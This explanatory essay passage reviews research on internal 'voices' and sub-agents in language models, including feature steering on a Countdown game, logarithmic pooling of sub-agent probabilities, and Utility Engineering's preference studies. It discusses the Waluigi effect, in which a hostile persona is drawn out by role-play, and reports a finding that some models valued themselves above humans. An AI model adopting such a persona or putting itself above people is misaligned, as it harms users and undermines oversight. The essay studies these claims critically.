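The check shows that Gemini can separate voices when a text has several speakers. But every debate had at least two, so the check doesn't show what Gemini would do with one person thinking aloud. Gemini might count someone who mutters "no, that's wrong, try the other way" as two people.

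### Amplifying surprise

Counting voices can't show that they help, so Kim and colleagues also intervened inside a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They searched its internal activity for *features*, patterns that tend to occur with a recognisable kind of text. One feature was active on words like "Oh!" when somebody in a conversation showed surprise.

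They strengthened or weakened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32, because (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. The model normally got 27.1% of 1,024 puzzles right. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

Strengthening the feature produced more questions, disagreements and changes of perspective. It also made the model check its results about 5.8 more times per puzzle, so surprise might help only through this extra checking. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, however, checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the improvement. The rest is whatever the counts of those habits didn't capture, which isn't necessarily debate.

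Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the large gain seems to come from surprise in particular rather than from conversation in general.

### Learning to argue

Kim and colleagues then tested whether a model would develop these habits in training without being directly rewarded for them. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown for 250 steps, with 90% of its reward coming from correct answers and 10% from correct formatting. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%.

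Self-questioning and disagreement became more common during training. By step 120, Gemini could distinguish two characters in the model's reasoning, which referred to themselves as "we". Changes of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer changes. Reconciliation hardly increased.

In another experiment, some models first learned to imitate dialogues between several characters, and others to imitate a single voice solving the same problems correctly. Both groups then trained on Countdown with the same kind of reward.

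| Model and stage of practice | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

Practice with dialogues about Countdown also helped models learn faster on an unrelated task, telling true political headlines from false ones. But a Qwen model eventually did as well on Countdown without seeing any dialogues, so for that model they mainly saved time. The dialogues may have contained more checking and abandoned attempts than the monologues. If so, the benefit could have come from seeing how to recover from mistakes rather than from the dialogue format.

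### One reward for all the voices

These experiments give little reason to think that the voices bargain. The reward in Countdown goes to the whole text, and training adjusts one network that writes every part. The voices exchange ideas and objections, but none has a veto or a share of the reward. They also don't carry wealth from one problem to the next, unlike the prompted agents in *Economy of Minds*. The lack of reconciliation also makes sense, because a compromise between two wrong sums is usually wrong too.

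The debate therefore resembles a division of labour more than bargaining between parties with different goals. The sceptical checker and the inventive proposer serve the same goal, and they are useful because they make different mistakes. To show that a voice had its own goal, researchers would need to find it pursuing the same thing across many problems, even when this led to a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' experiments didn't look for this.

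The written debate is part of how the model reaches its answer, because each new token depends on the text before it. But it doesn't reveal the whole mechanism, because the network does a lot of computation between tokens that doesn't appear in the text. A text with two voices also doesn't need two authors, since one novelist can write both sides of a quarrel.

Kim and colleagues found that strengthening the surprise feature activated a wider range of features linked to personality and expertise, even after controlling for text length. This suggests that the network represents varied characters, as a novelist's brain presumably does. A stronger test would be to suppress the features behind one voice and see whether the model pursued one goal less well but the others as well as before. Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether the model's reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group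 or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) are less cautious, claiming that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the reasoning models' advantage. Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on the original study, whose evidence doesn't fully support this claim. Kim and colleagues intervened only in small models, mostly on one arithmetic game, and their evidence about DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B is only correlational.

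The essay also describes possible future systems in which a voice that meets a hard subproblem starts a smaller society to solve it. This resembles the nested sub-agents of Ngo's coalitional agency, but it is a proposal, not a finding about current systems.

### Sub-agents as probabilities

Ngo has helped develop a mathematical theory of how such parts might combine. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) represents each sub-agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. For a language model, an outcome could be the next token. The theory assumes that an agent favours the outcomes it predicts, so a high probability represents a strong preference.

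The whole is a weighted geometric average of its members, which Lee and colleagues call a *logarithmic pool*. If member i gives outcome o the probability Pᵢ(o) and has weight βᵢ, the whole gives it

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights add up to one, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

Logarithmic pooling suits neural networks because of how they produce probabilities. A language model gives every possible token a score, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total. If several parts of the network contribute to the scores, adding their contributions has the same effect as multiplying their probabilities in a logarithmic pool.

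The rule also gives each member something close to a veto. Suppose one member gives an outcome a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.0001. With equal weights, the ordinary average is about 0.25, but the geometric average is about 0.007 before the division by Z. An ordinary average gives no member a veto and works like a random ballot.

Lee and colleagues measure a member's success by its expected *log score*, the average of log Pᵢ(o) over the outcomes that occur. A member benefits from joining the pool if this average is higher when outcomes follow the pool's probabilities than when they follow the member's own.

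### A pool that benefits both members

Suppose the household robot is choosing whether to clean, water the plants or recharge its battery. Its floor part and its plant part have equal weights, and both strongly favour recharging.

| | Clean | Water | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor part | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Plant part | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Geometric average | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.918 |
| Ordinary average | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

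The geometric average is √(0.08 × 0.02) = 0.04 each for cleaning and watering, and 0.90 for recharging. These three numbers add up to 0.98, and dividing each by 0.98 gives the third row.

Acting alone, the floor part has an expected log score of

0.08 log 0.08 + 0.02 log 0.02 + 0.90 log 0.90 = −0.375

In the geometric pool, this becomes

0.041 log 0.08 + 0.041 log 0.02 + 0.918 log 0.90 = −0.360

The plant part gains the same amount by symmetry. Each part gives up some of its preferred job, but the robot recharges more often, which both parts care about most. With an ordinary average, recharging stays at 0.90, and each part's score falls to −0.417 because the robot does that part's least favorite job more often.

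Lee and colleagues prove that an ordinary average of the members' probabilities can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Averaging spreads probability more widely than the members do on average, which lowers their scores overall.

With only two outcomes, even the geometric average can't help one member without hurting another. Suppose the robot must clean or water, and a member gives cleaning a probability of xᵢ. If the pool gives it x, the member's score changes by

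(x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

A member gains only if the pool gives its preferred job a higher probability than the member does. But the pool's probability always lies between those of its members. If the floor part gives cleaning a probability of 0.9 and the plant part gives it 0.6, the pool gives it about 0.79. The plant part's score then rises by 0.08, while the floor part's falls by 0.25. If the plant part gives cleaning only 0.2, the pool gives it 0.6 and both scores fall.

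A third outcome makes mutual gains possible because the members can agree on it. The robot's parts already agree on 90% of the probability. The proof that such pools exist uses the same kind of example, in which every member puts almost all its probability on one shared outcome and has a small private preference.

Members that disagree about most things do much worse. If the floor part's probabilities were (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and the plant part's were (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), pooling them with equal weights would lower each score from −0.394 to −1.703. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of members, such as those where each is almost certain of a different outcome, no choice of weights lets every member gain. The theory therefore explains how parts with similar aims can benefit from combining, but it is much less useful for parts in serious conflict.

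Suppose the floor part consists of a vacuuming part and a mopping part. Splitting it doesn't affect the robot's behaviour, as long as the two smaller parts pool to the original and share its weight. But Lee and colleagues prove that a member can gain from a pool while one of its own parts loses. This is a problem for any theory of coalitions within coalitions, since an agreement that benefits a sub-agent may give some of its parts a reason to object.

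### Can a probability stand for a goal?

The case for using log probability as utility is that language models learn mostly by increasing the log probability of their training text. Lee and colleagues also draw on *active inference*, a theory in which agents act to bring about what they predict. But predicting something is usually different from wanting it. A model that predicts a villain's next line well need not share the villain's aims. Reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct answers, so the probability of existing text is not their only training target.

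If the robot's floor part wants a high log score, it does best when the robot always recharges, which scores log 0.90 = −0.105. The same is true of the plant part. The pool recharges only 92% of the time, so both parts score lower than they could. An agent that maximised Harsanyi's weighted sum of the same log scores would always recharge. If the floor part instead wants the mixture (0.08, 0.02, 0.90), no pool could improve on that part's own probabilities, and the log score is the wrong measure of what it wants.

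An observer also can't use the theory to work out which parts a model contains. If a robot cleans half the time and waters half the time, its two members might each give both jobs a probability of 0.5. Or one might give cleaning 0.8 and the other 0.2, or one 0.99 and the other 0.01. With equal weights, all these pairs produce the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution in which every outcome is possible can come from any number of different members. Requiring all the members to gain rules out some of these descriptions but doesn't identify the right one.

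The theory has no counterpart to negotiating or enforcing a deal. Someone outside the pool sets the weights, and the calculation shows who gains.

### The friendly persona and its hostile twin

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the *Waluigi effect*, the claim that training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out a persona with the opposite traits, for instance by asking the model to play a role. The effect is named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Lee and colleagues argue that strengthening a benevolent "Luigi" persona also strengthens a hostile "Waluigi", as long as the model's overall behaviour stays close to what it was.

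A small example shows the reasoning. Suppose a model's replies are either friendly or hostile, and it pools three personas. Luigi gives a friendly reply a probability of 0.8, Waluigi gives it 0.2 and a neutral persona gives it 0.5. For the pool,

log(chance of friendly / chance of hostile) = (Luigi's weight − Waluigi's weight) × log 4

| | Luigi | Waluigi | Neutral | Chance of a friendly reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
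| Before | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Luigi strengthened, behaviour held fixed | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 57% |
| Luigi strengthened, behaviour free to change | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60% |

If Luigi's weight rises but the replies must stay the same, Waluigi's weight must rise too, because nothing else here can offset the change. The assumption that replies stay the same has some basis, since training methods often limit how far a model can move from its starting point. But developers who train a model to be friendlier usually want its replies to change. If the permitted change is as large as the one Luigi's added weight would cause, Waluigi's weight doesn't have to rise.

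Luigi could also gain weight from a second friendly persona, if the model contained one, without changing the replies or strengthening Waluigi. The general inequality in the proof allows for this, so the result is weaker than the claim that manifesting Luigi always brings out Waluigi.

One special case of the theorem gives a minimum increase in Waluigi's weight when Waluigi is the only persona that opposes Luigi and none of the others loses weight. But the weights must add up to one, so if Luigi gains weight and none of the others loses any, Waluigi must lose weight and the increase can't occur. The argument works in the table only because the neutral persona loses weight.

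A second theorem concerns how to make bad behaviour rarer. Lee and colleagues claim that deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it works better than only strengthening Luigi. In their model, a developer can change the probabilities only in certain directions and only by a small amount ε. To a first approximation, the largest possible reduction in the chance of bad behaviour is εs, where s measures how closely the available directions match that behaviour. Bringing out Waluigi adds a new direction, and the largest reduction becomes

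ε√(s² + t²)

where t measures what the new direction adds. If ε is 0.1, s is 0.12 and t is 0.16, the reduction rises from 1.2 to 2 percentage points.

This follows because a developer with more options can't do worse by choosing the best one. It requires that Waluigi add a new and relevant direction. The comparison also uses the same ε for the suppression step in both cases and leaves out any harm or unwanted change from bringing out a hostile persona first. Lee and colleagues give mathematical support for both theorems, but whether the method would help a real model is an experimental question. They describe "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for parts of a probability model, which need not correspond to any identifiable persona or circuit in a network.

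### Preferences that fit one utility function

Evidence from models' stated preferences seems to favour the single utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, swapping the order of the options and allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

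The answers varied, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. They gave more decisive answers, and their preferences formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in less than 1% of all sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if answers were chosen by coin toss.

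This is good evidence that the larger models' answers don't come from anything like the majority vote among Play, Eat and Sleep. It is weaker evidence against incomplete preferences, because the models couldn't decline to choose. If a model has no preference between x and y and picks whichever option comes first, swapping the order produces an even split, which the fitted utilities represent as indifference.

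An experimenter could distinguish the two with Gustafsson's apple-and-cent test, by making x slightly better and asking again. Larger models are more decisive, which does suggest that they have fewer gaps in their preferences, at least among these 500 outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow, and that these systems do more than repeat biases from the training text. Some of their findings were disturbing, including cases where a model valued itself above humans. But consistent answers alone don't show that a model acts on them. A model could also rank outcomes consistently because it had learned to predict what one consistent character would say. The 23 models they studied date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not hold for the much more capable systems released since.

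A model whose choices fit a single utility function could still have sub-agents. If its parts had merged in Harsanyi's way, with fixed weights, its choices would fit one utility function perfectly. The voices that Kim and colleagues describe are also compatible with a single utility function, because people who disagree about how to solve a puzzle can still want the same things.

Personas would be a more serious challenge. Mazeika and colleagues ask for a preference without assigning the model a role, so the answers may describe only its default persona. Other prompts might bring out other personas, each with its own consistent ranking of the 500 outcomes. Repeating the questions with different personas would show how much the utility function depends on the persona.
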